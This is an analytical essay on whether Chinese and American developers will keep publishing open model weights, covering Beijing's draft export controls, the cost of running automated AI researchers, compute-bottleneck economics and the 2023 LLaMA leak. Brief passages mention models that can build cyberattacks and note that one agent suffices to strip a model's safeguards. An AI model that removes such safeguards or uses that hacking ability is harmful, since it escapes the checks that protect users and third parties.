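By 22 October, six days after the notice, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and to license them overseas, according to *China wont stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". The registration form asks for the recipient, the destination and the intended use. A company that publishes weights can't know any of these, so registration mostly gives the ministry advance warning.

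That warning could still matter, because officials could stop granting licences automatically without writing a new law. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is still allowing open model releases while making clear that it can stop them.

### What companies did in 2026

In March 2026, Lambert expected companies to become less open, because few had a financial reason to publish their models when competing cost billions of dollars. He also expected funding for open frontier models to run out. Over the next eight months, mostly the opposite happened.

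Moonshot published Kimi K3 and then, on 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The second release is stronger evidence because Moonshot published the weights 19 days after the draft, even though the model meets at least two of the draft's conditions for restriction. It has about 3 trillion parameters and ranks near the top of general indexes.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tests official tolerance even more, because it can build complete cyberattacks on its own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the model's weights became public around the time the ministries proposed to ban exports of malicious-code generators. If Beijing regarded the spread of hacking ability as urgent, GLM-5.3 would have been an obvious release to stop.

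New developers have also begun releasing weights. Trivium China (2026) reports that on 30 June the delivery company Meituan published LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. In July, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. 荣 refers to an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, which suggests that Alibaba had done so by October.

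In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This is the clearest step towards closure by a Chinese developer in 2026, but Alibaba had usually kept its largest models closed and sold them through its cloud business, with Qwen 3.8 the exception. Alibaba also needs other companies' chips less than Moonshot does, because it rents out computing power itself.

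The evidence from Moonshot's own business is mixed. It charged roughly $12 per million tokens for Kimi K3, close to the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models and far above its own earlier prices, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*. Customers bought so much access that the company ran out of capacity. Moonshot now has paid access worth protecting, and publishing the weights makes that harder because any hosting company can offer the same model for less. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot cut its prices by a third for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Competition from hosts may be one reason, though closed rivals also put pressure on prices.

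Moonshot and Zhipu have so far protected their sales without keeping their weights from anyone for long. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights, and had planned a gap of about eleven days for Kimi K3. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 requires large companies to pass a security review, whereas DeepSeek published V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

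### Removing an ability before release

Moonshot also tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safer to publish by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the gain. Franzen reports that the score on Artificial Analysis's independent Cyber Index also rose, from 41 per cent for Kimi K3 to 64 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

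Near the threshold, a developer under pressure from its government could compromise by removing a model's dangerous abilities and releasing the rest. But the hacking results show that this is hard when an ability comes largely from general programming skill. Research ability would be even harder to remove, because it depends on the coding and analysis skills that customers pay for. A version without those skills would be of little use to most people who now download Kimi.

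### Keeping a research-capable model to oneself

A developer that publishes a research-capable model can still use it, but so can every competitor, and competitors with more chips can use it more. Suppose Moonshot has enough inference compute to run 1,000 automated researchers, and a rival without such a model has enough to run 10,000. If Moonshot publishes its model, it goes from being the only one of the two with automated researchers to having a tenth as many as the rival.

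This is a strong reason to withhold weights, and it reverses the effect of Moonshot's chip shortage. A company with few chips now benefits from releasing weights because others can serve its users, but near the threshold it would lose by releasing them because others could do more research with its model than it could.

The argument for secrecy weakens once rivals have equivalent models. The first Chinese developer to cross the threshold would give up a large advantage by publishing, but the fourth would give up very little and might still want the attention. If several Chinese developers crossed at nearly the same time, secrecy might therefore last only until one of the later ones decided that publishing was its best way to stand out. A developer can also cross the threshold without knowing it, because there is no agreed test for research ability. If Moonshot keeps publishing weights within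 two weeks of launch, they could be public before anyone has worked out what the model can do.

### What the Chinese state would want

Beijing could see a research-capable model as a strategic asset, a hazard, or both. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She could not tell whether the talk of export limits reflected concern about misaligned AI or about know-how leaking abroad. Either concern favours keeping the weights closed, whether to keep a dangerous model away from strangers or to avoid handing a valuable one to American companies with more chips.

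The draft catalogue would already cover such a model, because a Chinese model that could do nearly all the work of a lab's research staff would very likely rank in the world's top ten. Many automated research systems would also meet the conditions for agents that 荣 lists, such as breaking a task into 20 or more steps with high reliability, or running 60 or more agents together. Officials would only have to decide that open-sourcing no longer qualified for an automatic licence. The commerce ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, so Beijing could also delay each generation's release.

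There are also political reasons to release weights. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the forum that popular open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, especially while cheap American alternatives are scarce. Xi has also promised developing countries help with AI, and withdrawing the models would undercut that promise. But China could keep most of this influence by publishing good models a generation old, because very few users abroad need a model that can replace an AI lab's staff.

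On balance, the state has more reason to favour closed weights near the threshold, provided officials recognise the threshold in time. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks Beijing took the safety of the underlying models more seriously once they approached the frontier. If she is right, official concern should grow as the lag shrinks. But China's requirements for those models are still modest.

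### Denying the leader its profits

A follower may also release weights to hurt the leader. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and personally supports open models, calls them "inherently decelerationist". According to Interconnects, open models slow closed labs down by limiting what they can charge, which leaves the labs with less profit to spend on their next models, lower valuations and less money from investors. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American labs would have little reason to lobby against open models if they did not see them as a serious threat.

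This favours release, but more for China as a whole than for any one company. A company that publishes its weights bears all the lost sales itself, while all of the leader's competitors share the benefit. Moonshot has no particular reason to give up sales to help Zhipu. The Chinese state might have reason to support such releases, and it could compensate companies with subsidies or chips.

The tactic also works slowly. A cheaper rival might take several quarters to reduce a lab's revenue, and the loss would mainly limit the lab's next purchase of chips. If automated research makes fast progress on the chips a lab already has, open weights released seven months after the lab crosses the threshold would come too late to slow the most important part of that progress. Denying the leader its profits is therefore a better reason to release weights in the years before the threshold than in the months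 after it.

### Several companies and one government

Keeping weights private requires every capable developer to hold back, while publication requires only one to go ahead. Suppose *n* developers cross the threshold within a few months, each would publish with probability *r* if allowed to, and the government blocks all of them with probability *b*. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

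(1 − *b*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*)

If five developers each have a 30 per cent chance of releasing weights and the government blocks none of them, the chance that at least one does so is 83 per cent. If each company were half as willing, that would fall to 56 per cent. An even chance of a government block would instead cut the original 83 per cent to 42. These numbers are only illustrative, since they treat the companies' decisions as independent and real companies watch one another. But they show why Beijing's decision matters more than any one company's, including Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

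Chinese developers will probably keep releasing the weights of models that fall clearly short of the threshold, since the government allowed the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. The odds of release are perhaps even for the first Chinese model that can do nearly all of a lab's research. The reasons to withhold weights are stronger at that point, but officials have not yet blocked a major release, and they might not recognise in time what the model can do.

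### Who else might publish

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, American developers would become the main source of open models. The best American open model was about four months further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one, so the gap between open and closed models would grow by about that much at first. Open models capable of automating AI research would be prevented altogether only if American developers also withheld their weights.

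Their reasons differ. Lambert says only Nvidia has an excellent reason to publish, because people who use open models buy more chips. Google followed the same logic when it gave away the Android operating system to protect its search business. Weights capable of AI research would strengthen Nvidia's reason, because running automated researchers would take a lot of hardware. Amazon, the developer of Ergo, has a similar motive because it rents out computing power. But it is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it would lose something if open models cut into Anthropic's sales.

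Meta, OpenAI and Google are less likely to release the weights of their best models. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, and OpenAI and Google offer families of open models while selling access to their strongest models, as Scientific American notes. All three would gain from keeping a model capable of AI research to themselves, and they have enough chips to make good use of it.

Like Moonshot, the American start-up Thinking Machines is small and still needs attention. It published its first model, Inkling, in July. Lambert considers Inkling strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3, so the company would need to catch up considerably before its choice about releasing weights mattered.

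The July 2026 industry letter, which Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed, shows that open weights have powerful supporters in the United States, and it may make restrictions less likely. But it is weak evidence of what the signatories will publish themselves. Nvidia and Microsoft can profit from selling hardware or cloud services for other people's open models, and Meta kept Muse Wonder closed three months after signing.

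James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, expects competition from Chinese developers and smaller American labs to push the leading companies into releasing more capable open models. If he is right, a Chinese retreat from open releases would also reduce the pressure on American companies to release open models, and the lag between closed and open models could grow by more than four months.

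### Signs of a turn to closure

Several developments would show that Chinese developers were turning away from open weights, and most of them would be visible from outside:

- **Later weights.** Moonshot now publishes within about two weeks of launch. A gap of three months or more would suggest that paid access had become more valuable to the company than wide use.
- **Older or smaller open models.** If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all followed Alibaba in keeping their flagships closed, open models would continue to appear but would no longer show what Chinese labs could do.
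- **The final export catalogue.** The most important detail is whether open-sourcing keeps its automatic licence, and whether the top-ten models keep it too. Even if the wording stays the same, a company that announces open weights and then misses its own date without explanation may have met an official objection.
- **Testing before release.** A requirement to test models for research ability, and not only for hacking or forbidden content, would mean that Beijing was watching for the threshold itself.
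- **Fewer technical papers.** A lab that expects its methods to give it a lasting advantage has a reason to stop describing them, possibly before it stops publishing weights.

A single closed flagship would be weak evidence that Chinese developers will stop releasing weights, as Alibaba's history shows. Moonshot's next model with a new base will be more informative, because Moonshot has gained more than almost anyone from publishing and has few chips of its own. If it keeps that model closed while its paid service is short of capacity, it will be giving up users it could not have served itself. The most likely explanations will be that the government ordered it to or that the model is worth more to its own researchers.

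## How much computing power it takes to use a research-capable model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, computing power determines who can do serious research with them. The download costs almost nothing. Running one AI agent around the clock costs about as much as a modest salary, while research on the scale of a leading lab costs tens of billions of dollars a year. This section uses Kimi K3.1 Pro as an example because its size and prices are public. It can't yet do nearly all of a lab's research, and a model that could might cost much more or much less to run.

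### Fitting the model into memory

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, or half a byte, the weights take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. 问舟 (2026) gives both sizes in a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, and concludes that a single consumer machine has practically no chance of running the model. The real files are probably a little larger than 1.4 terabytes because, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot left some parts of the base model, such as the attention layers, at higher precision.

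The model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. According to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Nvidia's B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of this memory and costs about $50,000 to own. Eight B200s cost about $400,000 and can hold the weights, with about a tenth of their memory left for the text the model is working on. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for its model of that name, which is the same size. At Dean's price, 64 chips would cost $3.2 million.

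The arithmetic is much less demanding than the memory. Kimi K3 has 896 specialised subnetworks, called experts, in most of its layers, and sends each token through only 16 of them. About 104 billion parameters are therefore active at a time, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

104 billion × 2 = 208 billion operations per token

An Nvidia H100 can do roughly a million billion operations a second. An agent writing 50 tokens a second would use about 1 per cent of that, so a set of chips that served only one agent would be idle most of the time. But many agents can share one set of weights in memory, so although the first agent requires a lot of hardware, the next hundred require little more.

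### The price of an agent

Most people who want a few agents would therefore pay a hosting company, which spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured the model at 77 tokens a second, so an agent that spent some of its time waiting for its tools might average 50. At that rate, it would produce 4.32 million tokens a day and cost about $43. A thousand such agents would cost about $16 million a year.

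Agents also use a lot of input, because at each step an agent usually sends the model its instructions, its earlier work and the latest results. The host charges for all of it. New input costs $2 per million tokens, while cached input, which the host has kept from an earlier step, costs 20 cents. Moonshot AI reports that more than 90 per cent of Kimi K3's input in coding work comes from the cache. At 90 per cent, input costs an average of 38 cents per million tokens.

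There is no good public figure for how many tokens a research agent reads for each one it writes, so the ratios in this table are assumptions.

| Input tokens per output token | Share cached | One agent, per day | 1,000 agents, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $43 | $16 million |
| 10 | 90% | $60 | $22 million |
| 100 | 90% | $207 | $76 million |
| 100 | None | $907 | $331 million |

The last row shows how much caching affects the cost, but a competent user would rarely pay the amount in that row. A reasonable range for running a thousand agents is $16 million to $76 million a year.

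Weaker models cost far less. According to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), a million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $12 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 75 cents with either MiniMax's M3.1 Flash or DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak times. At these prices, a thousand agents using equal numbers of input and output tokens would cost about $19 million a year with Kimi and $1.2 million with either Flash model. A holder could use a cheap model for routine coding and save the expensive one for deciding which experiments to run.

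Willison reports that Moonshot's Highspeed version generates text two to three times as fast as the standard version and costs twice as much per token. Running an agent for a day would therefore cost four to six times as much. A small team trying to finish an experiment before a rival might still find that worthwhile.

Large, well-organised users could pay much less than these hosted prices by running the model themselves. A thousand agents each writing 50 tokens a second need about 10 million billion operations a second. Dean assumes that chips generating text reach about 10 per cent of their peak speed, so the agents' output would occupy about 100 H100s. Reading new input might take a few hundred more if the agents read 100 tokens for each one they wrote. Dean estimates that one H100's worth of computing power will cost $20,000 in 2026, which puts the cost of owning 400 at $8 million. This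 leaves out idle time and the engineers who keep the system running.

### Why agents also need chips for experiments

A thousand agents can propose far more ideas than a small holder can test. How much that matters depends on how well research labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

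*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so better thinking can replace many experiments. For example, a careful researcher might learn as much from one small test as a careless one learns from ten large ones. If σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, like lorries and drivers. Once every lorry has a driver, hiring more drivers doesn't move any more goods. The formulas that Cotra and Tadepalli used to estimate Anthropic's speed-up assume that σ is exactly 1.

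Suppose a company has as many automated researchers as a leading lab but only 1 per cent of its experiment compute. With equal weight on the two inputs, its research effort compares with the lab's as follows:

| Elasticity σ | Research effort, as a share of the lab's |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2.58 | 35% |

The company is a serious competitor if compute and labour are strong substitutes, but if they are strong complements, nearly all its researchers are waiting for chips.

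Most holders would be short of both inputs, because automated researchers also run on chips. A holder with 1 per cent of the lab's compute and 1 per cent of its labour would have 1 per cent of its research effort whatever the value of σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a developer's algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

The constant θ sets the overall scale, φ determines whether ideas become easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. This duplication helps small holders. If λ were 0.5, someone with 1 per cent of the lab's research effort would progress at 10 per cent of the lab's pace from the same starting point.

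### Two opposite estimates from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A lab that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, so they could infer σ from the size of the increase.

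The simplest version of Whitfill and Wu's model gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But AI models grew so much that a test at close to full scale became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which *K* is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford, and got σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

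The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab spent one-third as much on it as on training compute every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also means that adjusting for training compute adjusts for research compute too, leaving little except the number of employees to explain. The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute changed the answer, which should not have happened if its model were right.

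With σ above 1, AI labour can keep accelerating progress on fixed chips, causing a software intelligence explosion, if φ + λ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible. With σ below 1, an explosion requires φ above 1, meaning that every advance makes the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

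### Davidson's doubts about a hard bottleneck

If compute and labour are complements, fixed chips put a ceiling on the pace of research, however many AI researchers a lab adds. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ) times the original pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an estimate from American manufacturing, ρ = −0.4, which would limit AI research to about six times its current pace. He thinks the true ceiling is much higher, for several reasons:

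- **The estimates come from a narrow range.** Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital varying by a factor of about two. Automated research could increase it by several orders of magnitude.
- **Firms reorganise.** Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, probably because firms develop new methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might do this in weeks.
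- **AI labour can improve in quality.** Factory data describe what happens with more workers, not with smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that research would go six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.
- **Experiments get cheaper.** When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of ability on the same chips.
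- **Only one route has to work.** If large experiments are too expensive, researchers might learn enough from small ones, or improve the software around a model instead.

A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency doesn't let a lab run more of them. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments now than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

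This is a good argument against a strict limit but not against a partial one, because more large experiments might have made progress even faster. Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which implies a maximum speed-up of at least 32 times. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. He describes the note as rough and says more research could change his mind.

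Even a high ceiling means less for a small holder, because it multiplies what the holder's own chips allow. A lab with a thousand times as many chips would have a ceiling a thousand times as high. Small holders gain most if experiments on small models predict what will work in large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if a test at one-thousandth of full size is reliable, a developer can run a thousand useful tests with the compute for one frontier run. Someone with a few hundred chips could then find real improvements, although a leading lab could run far more of the same tests.

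### Splitting the chips

Dean projected that in late 2027, when AI does its research, the leading lab in the AI 2027 scenario would spend only 6 per cent of its compute on running AI researchers and 35 per cent on their experiments. The rest would go to generating training data (22 per cent), training runs (20 per cent), serving customers (13 per cent) and monitoring (4 per cent). He estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 1 per cent for AI research assistance and 4 per cent for experiments. He keeps the 2027 share for AI researchers at 6 per cent because they would already be plentiful, and more chips would be more useful for their experiments than for running more of them.

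Dean calls this part of his work a best guess rather than an informed forecast, and it assumes the scenario's extremely fast progress, but it is a useful guide to the cost of a full research programme. If running a thousand agents costs $16 million to $76 million a year, experiments in the same proportion would add roughly $90 million to $440 million. Data generation and training runs would bring the total to about $220 million to $1 billion.

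Even that programme would be tiny compared with Dean's imaginary lab, which runs 600,000 copies of its model at 430 tokens a second each. The lab would generate about 5,000 times as much text as a thousand agents at 50 tokens a second.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about five million and Meta 2.3 million, but both also use their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, and Google rents out many of its chips.

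Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. If 16 million were, at least eight million of them were outside the five frontier labs. At 400 H100s per holder, that would be enough for 20,000 holders to run a thousand agents each. This is a physical limit, not a forecast, because most of those chips are already being used for other work. Still, such a high limit suggests that money and motivation would restrict the number of holders before an absolute shortage of chips did.

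The spare computing capacity may not last. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's computing power and these growth rates continued, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Their demand is probably already making chips more expensive for everyone else. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May.

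### How many holders could do serious research

Nobody has published a count of organisations by how much AI research they could run. The costs above and Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough ranking, but the numbers below the top rank are guesses.

| What the holder can run | Cost per year | Likely number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $16,000 to $76,000 | Millions through a host, thousands on their own chips |
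| A thousand agents, with few experiments | $16 million to $76 million | Hundreds to a few thousand |
| A full research programme with a thousand agents | $220 million to $1 billion | Dozens |
| A full research programme on the scale of a leading lab | Over $10 billion | Five to ten |

One agent is enough to remove a model's safeguards or adapt the model to a narrow task. A thousand agents could write and test a lot of software, search for cheaper training methods, or look for flaws in other people's systems. Large companies, many governments and some well-funded start-ups could afford to run that many.

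Far fewer could pay for experiments on a proportionate scale. Moonshot probably could. Huxiu, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue passed $1 billion by August 2026 and could reach $2 billion by the end of the year. The top rank consists of the five labs in Epoch AI's estimate and perhaps a few others. Amazon and Microsoft might qualify, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they devote to their own frontier models. One or two large Chinese companies might also qualify.

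Publishing a research-capable model would probably increase the number of organisations running serious automated research programmes from a handful to a few dozen, some of which would be developers that already had good models of their own. That is enough to make an agreement among them much harder to reach, but it is far fewer than thousands of new frontier labs.

Holders can also move up the table for a short time by renting computing power. Running a thousand agents for one week would cost about $300,000 to $1.5 million. A criminal group or a small company could afford that once, for an important project. But it would need a cloud provider or host willing to serve it, which gives regulators a place to intervene.

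### If research needs much more inference

Models can improve their answers by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, argues that open weights will matter somewhat less if progress comes mainly from using more compute for this. Anyone who downloads free weights avoids paying to train the model but still has to pay to run it. If a model needs a hundred times as much compute for each task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks.

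Based on the figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hundredfold increase would raise the cost of an agent's output from $43 to $4,300 a day. A thousand agents would cost $1.6 billion a year, and most of the holders in the second row of the table would no longer belong there. Ord adds that the first AI systems to match human workers could cost more than the workers. An early research-capable model might therefore be public for some time before many people could use it for much research.

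Ord makes an exception for people who need excellent performance on only a few tasks. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon doesn't need a thousand agents, and buying more reasoning might make more models good enough to help. The same could apply to AI research if a single insight, such as a much cheaper way to train models, were worth spending $100,000 on reasoning.

How far the argument applies also depends on where developers spend the extra inference compute. In Ord's scenario, trained models stay near the level of GPT-5 while users pay for longer reasoning. But developers can also run a model extensively during training and build what it learns into the weights. Anyone who downloads those weights gets the benefit without paying to repeat the training.

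Moonshot took the second approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, adding reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields to the Kimi K3 base. Huxiu reports that the model scored about 11 points higher than Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, even though it costs less per token. The model's wordiness also gives Ord some support. Artificial Analysis found that it wrote 150 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. So far, though, better open models have not needed a hundredfold increase in running costs.

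### What falling costs do for small holders

A given level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of ability (the paper calls this the access effect), and anyone with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect).

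Better methods help small and large developers at the same time, so small developers gain abilities without necessarily catching up. A method that lets a university reproduce last year's best model usually also lets a large lab build a better one. Large developers therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and keep their lead as older abilities spread. The exception is when a task leaves little room for improvement. Leaders then gain little from better methods, and everyone else gradually catches up.

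Pilz and colleagues assume that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Open weights remove that restriction, so a university can use a research-capable model as soon as it can afford to run it, even if it can't yet afford to train one. Publishing the weights therefore greatly speeds up the access effect, while large labs still get most of the performance effect.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, is more optimistic about small budgets. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Why “Meek,” Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026) summarises its main result. The researchers compared a model that had a fixed training budget of $1,000 to one whose budget started at the same amount and grew 3.6-fold a year. Both benefited from better chips and algorithms. The gap in how well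 the two models predicted text grew at first and then shrank, even though the gap in spending kept growing.

The reason is diminishing returns. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30 per cent of a model's avoidable error. If a follower's error is 1, a leader with a thousand times as much effective compute has an error of about 0.34, so the gap is 0.66. Now suppose better methods and chips increase the follower's effective compute a thousandfold, while the leader's advantage grows to a millionfold. The follower's error falls to 0.34 and the leader's to 0.04, so the gap shrinks to 0.30.

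This is good evidence that a fixed sum of money will eventually buy an excellent text predictor, but weaker evidence that it will buy a model capable of research. A small difference in prediction error could mean a large difference in the ability to find a new training method, and reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that no human text contains. According to the brief, the result also might not hold for models trained on synthetic data, for new methods of building AI or in direct competition.

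According to the brief, better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months, and Epoch AI finds that chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. If the cost of running a model fell at the combined rate, a hundredfold increase in that cost would take about three and a half years to reverse. Open models follow their closed equivalents within months, so the cost would take far longer to fall than the open model would take to arrive, unless automated research made costs fall much faster.

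### Using a model and improving on it

Scott Alexander's claim that people can use a downloaded model but not improve it is too strong. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an improved version of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 56 to 61 per cent. 问舟 reports that Moonshot also replaced some of the attention layers with a more efficient design. Moonshot had the advantage of its own training data and software, but anyone with enough chips and skill could have attempted similar work once the Kimi K3 weights were public.

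Far more people have enough compute to make small improvements to a model. The methods that hobbyists developed for Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 needed very little compute, and PostTrainBench gives its agents one chip for ten hours. Open models can also do some of the improvement work. According to Moonshot AI, an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a model uses its chips. Someone with the published version could use it for the same kind of work.

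Alexander is closer to the truth about improvements large enough to match a frontier lab. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ operations to post-train its Grok 4 model, with no clear sign of a large gain in ability. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could do that much computing in three months. A holder with the 400 H100s needed for a thousand agents would take 20 years. Training a new base model of Kimi's size would also take a large amount of computing, and the holder would have to assemble the data for it.

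Automated research would make Alexander's claim less accurate by supplying the expertise that most holders lack. A university with a few hundred chips could have its agents design training data, tune the model and test small changes to its architecture without hiring anyone from a frontier lab. It would still have to choose improvements that took little computing power to test. The few dozen holders with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on experiments would be best able to improve a research-capable model, while everyone else could adapt it, make it cheaper to run and share what they learned.

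## What the public did with the LLaMA weights in 2023

In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, which let anyone download and modify a strong model. It is the best-documented case of thousands of people getting the same weights at once. Within three months, they had LLaMA running on laptops and could retrain its largest version on a single chip in a day, but they did much less to increase its underlying ability.

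### A limited release and a leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes a noncommercial licence and a plan to approve researchers case by case. Meta (2023) later counted more than 100,000 requests for access.

Few of those people could have trained such a model themselves. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) reports that training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. The models also performed unusually well for their size. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

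Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that a link to the files appeared on the forum 4chan on 3 March. The leaked model could only continue a piece of text. Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so that training was the obvious first job for anyone who downloaded it.

### From the leak to the Google memo

A week later, on 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a MacBook without using a graphics chip. In his notes on *llama.cpp* (2023), he wrote that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and did not know if it worked correctly. It produced about 18 tokens a second in his sample run, but the text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens.

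In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years for that. By 13 March, other people were running the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at 10 seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds per token.

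Also on 13 March, a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*) had an OpenAI model write 52,000 example instructions and answers, for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on these for three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. Five of the students who built Alpaca compared it blind with the OpenAI model, and Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. The group later took down its public demo, partly because the demo's content filters were inadequate.

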